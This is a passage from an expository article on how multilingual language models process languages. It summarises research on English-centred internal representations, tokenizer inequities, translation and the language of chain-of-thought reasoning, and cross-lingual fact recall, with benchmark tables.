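*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the lean is specific to English. The researchers ran 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia through several open models and used the logit lens to estimate the language at each layer. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, English dominated the middle layers even when the text was Chinese. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, had middle layers that were closer to Chinese when it processed English. These results, along with those from the Japanese models that Zhong and colleagues tested, suggest that models lean towards whichever language dominated their training.

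BLOOM, with its more balanced training, showed no clear language in the middle layers. The logit lens often fails on BLOOM, so this alone means little. But Wu and colleagues also compared hidden states directly, using 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs. If $h(w)$ is the hidden state for a sentence, $w'$ its translation and $u$ an unrelated sentence in the same language as $w'$, a shared space should satisfy

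$$\cos(h(w), h(w')) > \cos(h(w), h(u))$$

This held most clearly in the middle layers, and it held for BLOOM too.

Wu and colleagues call the shared region a semantic hub, after a theory in neuroscience that one brain region combines meanings from sight, hearing and the other senses. They think models bring very different inputs into the hub, work on them there, and convert the result into the form the output requires. In Llama 3, the hidden state for "5+3" was close to the one for "five plus three", and it was closer to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with a different value.

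Computer code seems to pass through the same region. When Llama 2 read the start of a Python list, "[1.0, 2.0,", the lens showed "and" in the middle layers, although the next item in the list was a number. "And" doesn't translate anything in the code, and it may have appeared only because it often follows a comma in English lists. An experiment on arithmetic is harder to explain this way. The researchers took sums such as "4=1+3" and, at the plus sign, pushed the hidden state from the English word "three" towards "two". When they used the most effective strength of push, the model wrote 2 and then completed the sum correctly in more than 90% of cases, giving "4=1+2+1".

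English words can therefore steer a calculation written entirely in digits. It seems more likely that digits, code and Chinese share a common set of representations than that Llama translates sums into English prose and back. These representations would lie closest to English words because the training data contained so many of them. If so, finding "flower" between "fleur" and 花 is also poor evidence that the model translates through English.

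### More English without less of everything else

A lean towards English does not necessarily make a model worse at other languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of more English text from the effect of less text in other languages, since the two usually occur together. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

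With a fixed total of 100 billion tokens, every extra token of English replaced one from another language. The loss in the other languages stayed about level until English reached roughly 40% of the data, then rose. In another set of runs, the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, up to 60% of a total of 225 billion, which barely hurt performance in the other languages.

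Llama 2's weakness in Chinese may therefore have more to do with how little Chinese it was trained on than with how much English. The experiment can't confirm this, because the relevant runs stopped at 60% English, while Llama 2's share was about 90%. Foroutan and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text and answered test questions. They did not test whether the hidden states moved closer to English as its share grew.

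They tested whether English is unusually helpful for learning other languages. Some models learned Slavic languages alongside a lot of English, others alongside a lot of Russian. When English or Russian made up at most 50% of the text, the two helped about equally. At 60% and above, when little text remained for the smaller languages, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of both gave the lowest loss. English is useful because there is so much good text in it, but a related language can replace it.

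Models that spent the first quarter of training on English alone ended up with about the same loss in other languages as models that saw every language from the start. Adding languages also did little harm. With English fixed at 40 billion tokens, its loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, as long as the others kept their natural proportions. When the researchers increased the share of the smallest languages, the loss in some of the other language groups rose by up to about 0.1. A rise of 0.1 means that the model gave the correct next token roughly 10% less probability. The researchers blame the poor quality of much of the text in the smallest languages.

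### How one text becomes more tokens

The tokenizer favours some languages before the model has learned anything. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) explains the usual way of building one. The procedure starts with single letters, then repeatedly finds the two pieces that most often appear next to each other in a large collection of text and adds the combined piece to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. If most of the text is English, most of the words that become single tokens will be English too.

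Silfverström tested twelve recent models on 3,000 sentences for the company Klang, and all of them used more tokens for each of four Nordic languages than for English. Swedish took between 32% and 68% more, and Finnish up to twice as many. Single words can also show the difference. OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which has a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, encodes "meeting" as one token and the Swedish "mötet" as two, "mö" and "tet". This example slightly exaggerates the problem, because "mötet" means "the meeting", which probably takes two tokens in English as well.

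Other languages need many more tokens for the same text. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) compared tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Amharic, the most widely used language in Ethiopia, took 10 times as many tokens as English in older tokenizers and still 6.8 times as many in the newest commercial one. In 2023, the year of Zhang and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's tokenizer used 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian, according to *Language model tokenizers introduce unfairness between languages* (2023).

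The following examples apply the recent figures to a document that is 1,000 tokens long in English and to a model that can take in 100,000 tokens at once.

| Language | Tokens for the same document | English tokens' worth of text that fits |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Swedish | 1,320–1,680 | 60,000–76,000 |
| Finnish | up to 2,000 | as little as 50,000 |
| Indigenous South American languages | 1,600–2,700 | 37,000–62,000 |
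| Amharic (newest commercial tokenizer) | 6,800 | 15,000 |

The Nordic figures come from Silfverström's sentences and the others from Camara's legal text, so small differences between rows mean little. Companies usually charge by the token, so an Amharic speaker would pay nearly seven times as much for the same document. The loss of context can also affect quality. In *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 quotes the Indian investor Pratyush Choudhury on chatbots that tutor students. A good tutor has to remember a student's earlier mistakes, and in some languages that history fills the context much sooner.

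Longer token sequences also take more computation. In the attention step, a model compares each token with itself and every earlier one, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ tokens. Doubling $n$ roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so *The Token Tax* (2026) estimates that the training cost quadruples too. That figure is closer to an upper limit, since much of the other computation in each layer only doubles.

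A model's first layers have to reassemble words that the tokenizer has split. Harrasse and colleagues' tokenizer split the English "reading" into "read" and "ing", which both mean something, but cut the Arabic for "the radar" into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". Arabic averaged 1.97 tokens per word against 1.53 for English, and 89% of its pieces were meaningless, compared with 58% for English. Layers 0 to 3 were taken up with reassembling Arabic words, and the features for the answer received a weaker signal. The middle layers still developed the same shared representations.

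Such splitting could partly explain why models do worse in some languages. *The Token Tax* tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that accuracy was lower where words broke into more tokens. But a language with little text on the web is likely to have both a small share of the tokenizer's vocabulary and little training data, so the correlation can't show how much of the lower accuracy is due to the tokenizer.

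### Fairer tokenizers, balanced data and parallel text

Equal data is not enough to make a tokenizer fair. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett et al., 2025) trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages and found large gaps between languages even when each had the same amount of text. The gaps shrank when each language had a suitable vocabulary size, but not when the vocabulary was simply enlarged. They also shrank when tokens could run across spaces, so that a common phrase could become a single token.

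A chatbot normally needs one vocabulary for all its languages, which limits how many tokens each language can have. Hugging Face's *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream* calculates that even 4,000 tokens for each of 340 languages would add up to more than a million. The smallest Llama 2 has 7 billion numbers in total and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. With vectors of that size, 1.36 million tokens would need about 5.6 billion numbers for the input step and as many again for the output step.

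Languages can share entries, however. Camara found that a vocabulary built from Portuguese lowered the ratio of Guarani and Quechua tokens to English ones by about 24% compared with the global tokenizers, although neither language is related to Portuguese. Asturian, a small language in Spain, benefits similarly from its Latin script and its resemblance to Italian, according to IT之家. These results show that better tokenizers save tokens, but not that a fairer tokenizer would make a model lean less towards English. The example of Baichuan-2 suggests that some language would probably still dominate if the training data were lopsided.

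Balanced pretraining has better support, at least in small models. It brought back the missing Arabic features in Harrasse and colleagues' experiment, and BLOOM shows that a large model need not have a clear dominant language. But Foroutan and colleagues' results suggest that developers who want better answers in Arabic should add good Arabic text before they cut the English. Cutting English might make the hidden states more neutral without improving the model's Arabic.

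The case for parallel text, in which the same passage appears in several languages, is the least tested of the three. Harrasse and colleagues' story models learned from translations, but they were also smaller and shallower than the others, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the translations. The larger models developed shared middle layers from ordinary web text, so a network doesn't need matched translations to connect its languages. Translations might still strengthen the weak links from Arabic words to shared concepts. They would do less to correct a lean in content, because a Japanese translation of an American web page about schools would still have the school year starting in September.

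## Translating first and writing out the reasoning in English

A model that already translates well internally should gain little from having the question translated first. Researchers can test this on any model because they need only its answers. They have mostly used arithmetic problems.

### Arithmetic in eleven languages

Most of these studies use the Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark, or MGSM. Shi, Suzgun and colleagues built it for *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) from 250 English word problems in GSM8K, each of which takes two to eight steps to solve. Professional translators put the problems into ten other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili, and signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The answers are ordinary numerals in every language.

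The researchers gave GPT-3 and Google's PaLM a few worked examples and then a new problem. One German problem is about Roger, who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. They compared four ways of getting the answer:

- The model reads the German problem and gives only the answer.
- It reads the German problem and reasons in German.
- It reads the German problem and reasons in English.
- Google Translate turns the problem into English, and the model reasons in English.

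The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over all eleven languages, including English.

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning in the question's language | Reasoning in English | Question translated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11.7 | 26.4 | 31.6 | 45.6 |
| PaLM | 18.6 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3 gained most from translation in the languages it handled worst. It solved 0.4% of the Telugu problems when it reasoned in Telugu, 5.6% when it reasoned in English, and 42.8% when Google Translate first translated them into English. Switching the reasoning to English barely helped because GPT-3 still had to read the Telugu. If it had translated Telugu well internally, it would have scored near 42.8% without Google Translate.

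PaLM gained much less from translation. Its Telugu score rose from 45.6% to 49.6%, while its Thai score fell slightly, from 52.8% to 50.8%. This could mean that PaLM already translates internally, or that it can process Telugu and Thai well enough without English.

Translating first can also lower scores. Hendy and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer GPT models. Translation raised one model's Bengali score from 14.1% to 47.6% but lowered its Spanish score from 59.2% to 49.2%. If the model had been translating Spanish internally with the same losses, it should have scored about 49% on the Spanish originals too. The Spanish drop is probably real, since it is about 2.3 standard errors if the two runs are treated as separate samples. The German and French scores fell by only about three points each, which could be chance.

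### When the model is its own translator

Google Translate may have supplied a skill that GPT-3 and PaLM lacked. Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues (2023) removed this outside help in *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* They had each model translate the question into English and then answer its own translation, a method they call self-translation.

"Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?" tested seven models on five tasks, including MGSM and questions about cause and effect. On average, self-translation beat direct answering for every model, by 0.3 points for the smallest and 3.5 points for the largest, a 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA whose score rose from 43.1% to 46.6%. The larger models gained more in widely used languages than in low-resource ones, probably because they translated the widely used languages better. A dedicated translation system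 still gave better results than self-translation, but its lead shrank as the models grew.

Since self-translation adds no outside knowledge, the models must have had abilities in English that they didn't fully use when they read the original question. This is evidence against the idea that models translate internally as well as they do on request, but it doesn't rule out that they translate internally and do it badly. A model that writes out a translation can use all its layers for every word, whereas an internal translation has to fit into part of a single pass through them.

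Some of the gain may also come from how researchers build these tests. Etxaniz and colleagues note that all their datasets are translations, mostly from English. Translating a question back may therefore recover something close to the original, whereas a user's own question in Basque or Thai has no original to recover. The team also used Google Translate for many of the prompt templates in the direct condition, and acknowledges that these were probably worse than prompts written by native speakers.

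The worked examples in a prompt can affect scores more than translation. When PaLM reasoned in English about untranslated questions, it averaged 51.3% with examples in the language of the question but only 34.7% with English examples. In *Blessing of Multilinguality* (Tu, Xue and Shi, 2025), GPT-3.5 scored 44.2% on MGSM's low-resource languages with English examples, 51.0% with examples in several widely used languages and 54.9% with examples in the language of the question. The examples' reasoning was always in English. Even adding irrelevant non-English sentences to the prompt helped somewhat. A low score on untranslated questions may therefore be partly due to a prompt that steered the model towards English, so comparing scores on untranslated and translated questions can overstate how weak the model is in the other language.

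### Where translation still helps

By 2025, translating problems into English first could improve accuracy only slightly in widely used languages, at least for school arithmetic. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong et al., 2025) tested the 14-billion-parameter version of s1, an open model that writes long English reasoning before it answers. Given MGSM problems in every language and made to reason in English throughout, the model solved 94.4% of the English originals, 93.6% of the Spanish problems and 59.6% of the Swahili ones.

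The English originals amount to perfect translations, so these figures are an upper limit on what a translator could add. Translation could add less than one point for Spanish and up to 35 points for Swahili, although real translations would lose some of this. A Swahili speaker with a maths problem would still do well to translate it first, while a Spanish speaker would have little reason to.

Translation is riskier when the meaning depends on the wording, as in a pun or a question about a custom that has no English name. GPT-4o also did better on Moskvina and colleagues' short scenarios in Spanish and Catalan than in English, so translating them into English would probably have made its answers worse.

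### English as a habit of reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models such as s1 to write a long chain of thought before answering. Much of this chain of thought is in English even when the question isn't. *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer* (2025) reports that English appeared in the reasoning even when the whole prompt was in another language.

In s1, the habit came from very little training. Its developers trained Qwen2.5, a multilingual model, on 1,000 English examples of reasoning about science and mathematics. Before this training, Qwen2.5 answered MGSM questions in the language of the question, even after seeing worked examples with English reasoning. Afterwards, at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's reasoning were entirely in English, whether the question was in Japanese, Russian, Thai or Chinese. The examples seem to have changed which language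 the model writes in, since a thousand of them can hardly have taught it what it knows about numbers.

This English reasoning still refers to the original wording of the question. One Japanese problem asks how many rolls of fibre a robe takes if it needs two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white. s1 quoted the Japanese phrase 白色の繊維をその半分用いる, glossed it as "white fibers the half amount" and worked out that その ("that") referred to the blue fibre. It then discussed how a different Japanese wording would have changed the problem. Yong and colleagues call this pattern "quote-and-think" and argue that it goes beyond translation. The gloss is a translation, but a model that had translated the question and discarded the Japanese could not have returned to its wording. s1 seems instead to have understood the Japanese directly and written its reasoning in English.

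### Making a model reason in another language

Simply asking a model to reason in another language often fails. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 series to think in French about French competition problems. Language-identification software classified about 97% of the reasoning as English. When they asked in Japanese for Japanese reasoning, about 80% was in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. The model defaulted to English and Chinese because they were the main languages of R1's reasoning data.

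A more reliable method is to write the first words of the reasoning for the model. The researcher inserts a phrase in the desired language, such as the German for "By request, I will start thinking in German", just after the marker that opens the reasoning, and the model continues from there. A German opening makes another German word more likely. Yong and colleagues used a translation of "Okay, let me try to figure this out". The largest version of s1 did 48% of its reasoning in the requested language when given an instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and 96% when given the opening phrase.

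The opening phrase often lowers accuracy, especially on harder problems. Qi and colleagues tested two families of open models on MGSM, GPQA (difficult science questions) and AIME (an American mathematics competition). The table shows the results for the largest model in each family, averaged over languages. "Match" is the percentage of answers with reasoning in the requested language.

| Model and test | Match, instruction only | Match, opening phrase | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, opening phrase |
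|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| R1 32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| R1 32B, AIME | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Skywork 32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| Skywork 32B, GPQA | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
| Skywork 32B, AIME | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

On AIME, both models lost about a third of their correct answers. Poor translation of the questions can't explain this, because the models saw the same questions both times. MGSM was less affected, partly because the models already tended to follow the instruction there and so were already doing less of their reasoning in English.

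The drawbacks of reasoning in a language other than English also depend on the language. When Yong and colleagues combined all their methods of forcing the language, the largest s1 scored 90.5% in widely used languages, compared with 91.2% when it reasoned in English. The gap was larger in low-resource languages, at 73.4% compared with 80.8%. Reasoning in Swahili also took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French, probably because the tokenizer splits Swahili into more pieces.

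Making a model reason in a language other than English sometimes raises its accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave general-knowledge exam questions to a 70-billion-parameter model from the R1 series. When they only instructed it to think in Spanish, 9% of its reasoning was in Spanish and its accuracy was 68%. With a Spanish opening phrase, those figures rose to 78% and 79%. Bengali and Hindi improved by similar amounts. In English, the opening phrase raised accuracy by only two points, so the presence of a phrase alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the accuracy of one of the smaller Qwen3 models fell from 42% to 20% in Yoruba, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

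### Reading in Swahili and writing in Swahili

A low score in Swahili could come from trouble reading the question or trouble reasoning in Swahili. Yong and colleagues separated the two by testing every combination of question language and reasoning language on the 14-billion-parameter s1. The table shows some of the results as percentages of MGSM problems solved. "Own" means the language in the left-hand column.

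| Language | Question own, reasoning own | Question own, reasoning English | Question English, reasoning own | Both English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 44.4 | 59.6 | 84.0 | 94.4 |
| Telugu | 54.4 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 94.4 |
| Bengali | 79.2 | 86.8 | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| Japanese | 82.0 | 83.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Chinese | 89.2 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 94.4 |
| Spanish | 93.6 | 93.6 | 95.2 | 94.4 |

Switching the reasoning from Swahili to English adds 15 points, but switching the question adds almost 40. When the model read the problems in English, it could reason in Swahili and get 84% of them right. Most of its failures on Swahili questions therefore look like failures to understand the question, a weakness in the language that is easy to mistake for a detour through English.

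The small differences in the table mean little. With 250 problems and an accuracy near 90%, each score has a standard error of about two points, so Chinese reasoning about English questions (96.8%) is not clearly better than English reasoning (94.4%). English had the highest average of the eleven languages s1 reasoned in, at 84.4%, but French was almost level at 83.7%. Chinese averaged 82.2%, even though Qwen2.5 learned from a lot of Chinese text.

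### Training a model to reason in the user's language

Training can replace the opening phrase, but teaching a model to write in a language is easier than teaching it to reason well in that language. Qi and colleagues trained a small R1 model on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. It then wrote nearly all its reasoning in the requested language for Thai and Telugu, and about 80% for Japanese. But its accuracy fell on every test, and training on 250 examples recovered only a little of the loss.

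Training that concentrates on English and Chinese can also weaken a model's ability in other languages. DeepSeek made the smaller R1 models by training existing ones on about 800,000 examples of reasoning in these two languages. The 14-billion-parameter version solved 22.4% of the Telugu problems in MGSM, while s1, which started from a closely related model but was trained on only 1,000 English examples, solved 59.6%. Yong and colleagues suspect that the longer training made the R1 model lose much of its ability in Telugu.

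The most thorough attempt so far to move a model's reasoning out of English is a Japanese case study from July 2026, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* by Yuu Jinnai of CyberAgent. It describes how to build an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons only in Japanese. Jinnai started with a version of Qwen-3 that another team had trained on a large amount of extra Japanese text. Jinnai first trained it briefly on English reasoning that a larger model had translated into Japanese, so that it would learn the format.

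The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it tried many problems and became more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. At first, it received partial credit for using the right format, for reasoning in Japanese and for reaching the right answer. A stricter stage then required a correct answer in the right format. Without the brief initial training, an average of 58% of the batches had the same reward for every attempt, so the model could learn nothing from those batches. With the initial training, the figure stayed below 7%.

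The finished model reasoned in Japanese on every test, even when the instructions were entirely in English. The extra Japanese text was essential. When Jinnai tried the initial training and the lenient stage on the ordinary Qwen-3, without that text, only 6 of 192 reasoning samples contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps. A reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, and Qwen-3 hardly ever reasoned in Japanese.

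The Japanese reasoner roughly matched models that reasoned in English on most English tests of mathematics, science and coding, but fell behind them on the Japanese versions. Jinnai attributes this to the training problems, most of which were in English even though the reasoning about them was in Japanese. This fits the results from s1, where reading the question mattered more than the language of the reasoning.

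Reasoning in Japanese also didn't make the model better at questions about Japanese culture. It scored 86.7% on a test of everyday moral judgements in Japan and 85.8% on a test of cultural bias, while the model it was trained from scored 88.3% and 97.9%. It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so the training probably weakened its social judgement in general by concentrating on mathematics and code. Yong and colleagues also found only small and inconsistent gains on culture-specific questions when they made s1 reason in the language of the question.

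### Answers that form before the reasoning ends

English reasoning would matter less if the model had already reached its answer and the rest of what it wrote had no effect on it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They had three R1 models reason about MGSM and AIME problems in the language of the question. They then cut the reasoning off at different points, from the beginning to the end, and made the model answer immediately.

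A correct answer after 10% of the reasoning is not very informative if that 10% already contains the answer. To exclude such cases, they defined a latent reasoning score:

$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1-g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

Here $r$ is the fraction of the reasoning given to the model, and $a(r)$ is the share of problems it then answers correctly. Of those correct answers, $g(r)$ is the share for which the right number already appears in the given text. The score is high if the model often answers correctly before the answer appears in the reasoning.

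Dividing this score by the average accuracy over all the cut-off points gives the share of correct answers that came before the written answer. The figures below are for the 32-billion-parameter model on MGSM.

| Language | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score | Score as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
| German | 0.67 | 0.51 | 76% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
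| Japanese | 0.63 | 0.47 | 75% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning is much weaker in low-resource languages. That is true in absolute terms, but the last column suggests that this is mostly because the model solves fewer Swahili problems. When it does solve one, it reaches the answer internally before writing it at least as often as in English.

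On competition problems from AIME, the score was 0.06 in English and at most 0.04 in the other languages. The model could often solve a school problem within its layers, but on hard problems it rarely had the right answer before writing it down.

Some of the early answers on MGSM may come from memory, since the problems have been public for years. Liu and colleagues took problems that the model had solved without any reasoning and changed one number in each to make the old answer wrong. Without reasoning, the largest model still gave the old answer at least once in ten tries for 27% to 47% of the problems, depending on the language. About a tenth of the changes accidentally left the answer the same, so these figures are slightly too high. Memory therefore explains some of the early answers, but probably not most. The test doesn't show how many answers the model computed, because it measured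 how often the model repeated the old answer, not how often it found the new one.

The researchers also describe the hidden path to the answer as centred on English. The logit lens showed the correct number rising through the layers in much the same way in every language, and hidden states for widely used languages were the most similar to those for English. German stayed similar to English even when the model got the German problem wrong. Shared concepts that lie closer to English would explain these results at least as well as translation would.

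### Whether the written text does the work

To test whether a model uses its written reasoning, Zhao and colleagues replaced a number in the last sentence of that reasoning with a wrong one and checked whether the model gave that number as its answer. The 32-billion-parameter R1 model did so for 12% of the English problems and for 40% to 61% of the problems in the other ten languages.

This could mean that the model depends more on its written reasoning outside English, or that it is worse at noticing mistakes there. A model that doesn't copy a wrong number may still be using its written reasoning, just as a careful student who finds a wrong total goes back to the earlier steps. English also isn't always the exception. A 70-billion-parameter R1 model copied the wrong number least often in Chinese (7%, against 24% in English), and two Qwen3 models rarely copied it in any language.

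Zhao and colleagues also gave a 14-billion-parameter R1 model the reasoning it had written for the same problems in another language. It solved 87% of the Telugu problems with its Chinese reasoning, but only 40% of the Chinese problems with its Telugu reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore has a large effect on the answer, but its language matters too. When the researchers translated weak Swahili or Telugu reasoning into English, the model usually made better use of it, although the steps were the same.

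The language of the reasoning also affects answers to questions that have no single solution. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, gave four models 100 open-ended English questions. They had the models reason in one of 15 languages but always answer in English, and collected 15 answers to each question. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model produced about 4.3 different answers out of 15 when it reasoned in English, compared with an average of 5.4 in other languages and 6.2 in Hebrew. This difference suggests that the reasoning influences the answer.

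The extra variety was not always useful. Across the four models, the average quality rating fell by one or two points out of 100 when the reasoning was not in English, but one model's rating fell from 95.8 to 89.2 with Hebrew. A model's weaker control of a language may add some variety by making answers more random. Languages whose hidden states were further from those for English tended to produce more varied answers, while Chinese, which was close to English, added almost no variety in the 8-billion-parameter model. When Xu and Zhang mixed reasoning languages, the answers covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values.

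The written English is therefore part of the reasoning on hard problems, where models rarely reach the answer without it. On easy problems, the model could often have answered without it. Some of the text does not help solve the problem. About 85% of the reasoning traces from Jinnai's Japanese model began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, a pattern it learned during reinforcement learning. An RL-trained model that Liu and colleagues examined often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then kept checking it.

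Changing the language of the written reasoning doesn't necessarily change the middle layers much. Jinnai compared the Japanese reasoner with the model it came from, which usually reasoned in English. Under the logit lens, the two models looked similar until the last few layers, where the original model shifted to English words and the Japanese reasoner shifted to Japanese words.

Most experiments on whether models use their reasoning had them reason in the language of the question. Fewer have tested English reasoning about a question in another language, the case that matters most for a multilingual chatbot. Researchers could plant an error in the English reasoning about a Swahili problem and see whether the Swahili answer repeats it.

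### A better answer or reasoning the user can read

A chatbot's English reasoning is of little use for checking its answer if the user reads no English. Qi and colleagues argue that reasoning in the user's language could help people supervise a model and trust it, although they did not test this on users. When the open models of 2025 reasoned in the user's language, they often lost almost no accuracy on school problems in Spanish or German. They lost about a third of their correct answers on competition mathematics, and in low-resource languages the loss could be large even on easy problems.

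Some compromises reduce accuracy less. Yong and colleagues let s1 finish its reasoning in English, then added the word for "wait" in the user's language so that it would continue in that language. The largest version lost no accuracy, and about 30% of its reasoning was in the user's language when that language was widely used. In low-resource languages, it continued in English. Translating the English reasoning for the user afterwards can't lower the accuracy of the answer, but the user has to trust the translation, which is likely to be worst in the languages where the model makes the most mistakes.

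## Facts a model recalls in one language and misses in another

The three types of multilingualism should produce different patterns of factual mistakes. A compound or subordinate model should recall the same facts in every language, except when the subordinate model mistranslates, while a coordinate model should recall different facts in each.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives the capital of Canada as an example of a fact that a model can get right in English and wrong in Chinese. Asked in Chinese, Llama 2 answered 多伦多 (Toronto). The table shows what four explanations predict.

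| Explanation | Before the last layers | What should fix the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model translates through English and slips on the way out | the English word "Ottawa" | a better translation of "Ottawa" |
| The model has a separate store of facts for Chinese | Toronto, or no clear answer | learning the fact from Chinese text |
| The languages share the fact, but its link to the Chinese name is weak | the concept of Ottawa, which the logit lens may show as "Ottawa" | more practice with the Chinese name |
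| The model misreads the question | a wrong answer, or no clear answer | a clearer question |

The lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers. This counts against a separate Chinese store and against a misreading, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations. A translation error seems unlikely, because a poor translator might misspell 渥太华, the Chinese name for Ottawa, but would hardly write Toronto's name instead. It seems more likely that both cities' Chinese names were candidates and the model produced the more familiar one.

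### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Well-known facts appear in many languages, so a model that answers correctly in both German and English may have learned the fact separately in each. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using facts that only one language's Wikipedia covers. They searched the Wikipedias of 12 languages for articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 languages. Google's Gemini wrote questions from these articles and translated them, and human annotators checked the results. This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

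For example, Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, a fact well known on German websites but rarely mentioned elsewhere. A coordinate model should know this only in German, while a subordinate model should do equally well in German and English because it would work out the answer in English either way.

Goldman and colleagues calculated two scores. Overall success is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly in both the source language (German in this example) and the test language. The transfer score is the percentage of the questions it got right in the source language that it also got right in the test language.

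| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Olmo 2 (7B) | 1.6 | 17.2 |

Dividing the first score by the second shows that Gemini 2.0 Pro answered about 64% of the questions correctly in their source language. Roughly two thirds of those answers carried over to other languages, which is more than a strictly coordinate model would transfer but seems to be fewer than a compound or subordinate one would.

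The researchers then gave the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly specific hints. Its transfer score was 62.3% without help, 70.0% when they named the source language and 75.8% when they gave the title of the Wikipedia article. With the article itself, still in the source language, the score rose to 96.0%. The model could therefore understand the question, find the answer in a foreign text and write it in the right language, so most of its failures must have come from retrieving the fact from memory.

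### How much of the gap is chance

The transfer score exaggerates the problem, because a model that is unsure of a fact may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose it gets a question right half the time in German and half the time in English. The languages are then equal, but after a correct answer in German, the English answer is still wrong half the time. If $s$ is the model's success rate on a question and is the same in both languages, the expected transfer score is

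$$\frac{\text{average of } s^2}{\text{average of } s}$$

If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, this would be $(1/3)/(1/2)$, or 67%. A model with no language gap could in principle get a score like GPT-4o's.

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) therefore asked every question ten times and fitted a line $t = ms$ through the results, where $s$ is the success rate in the source language and $t$ is the average rate in the others. The slope $m$ is 1 if these rates are equal. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the old transfer score was 61%, but the slope was about 0.82, so about half of the apparent loss was due to the way the old score is calculated.

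The rest of the gap has persisted. Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that newer models had almost closed the gap in school mathematics but had made no such progress on ECLeKTic.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that a model's answers also vary more outside the source language, and that this variation is a key cause of the gap. When they combined several answers to reduce this variation, transfer scores rose by up to 12 points. A model with no access to the fact would not gain much from combining answers.

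### Names in another script

Models transfer ECLeKTic facts much better between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian, two unrelated languages that both use the Latin alphabet, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. These extremes are based on few questions (only 16 came from German), but the same pattern appears across Bajpai and colleagues' 20 models, where the slope averaged 0.79 for languages with the same script and 0.62 for languages with different ones. In mathematics, script made almost no difference.

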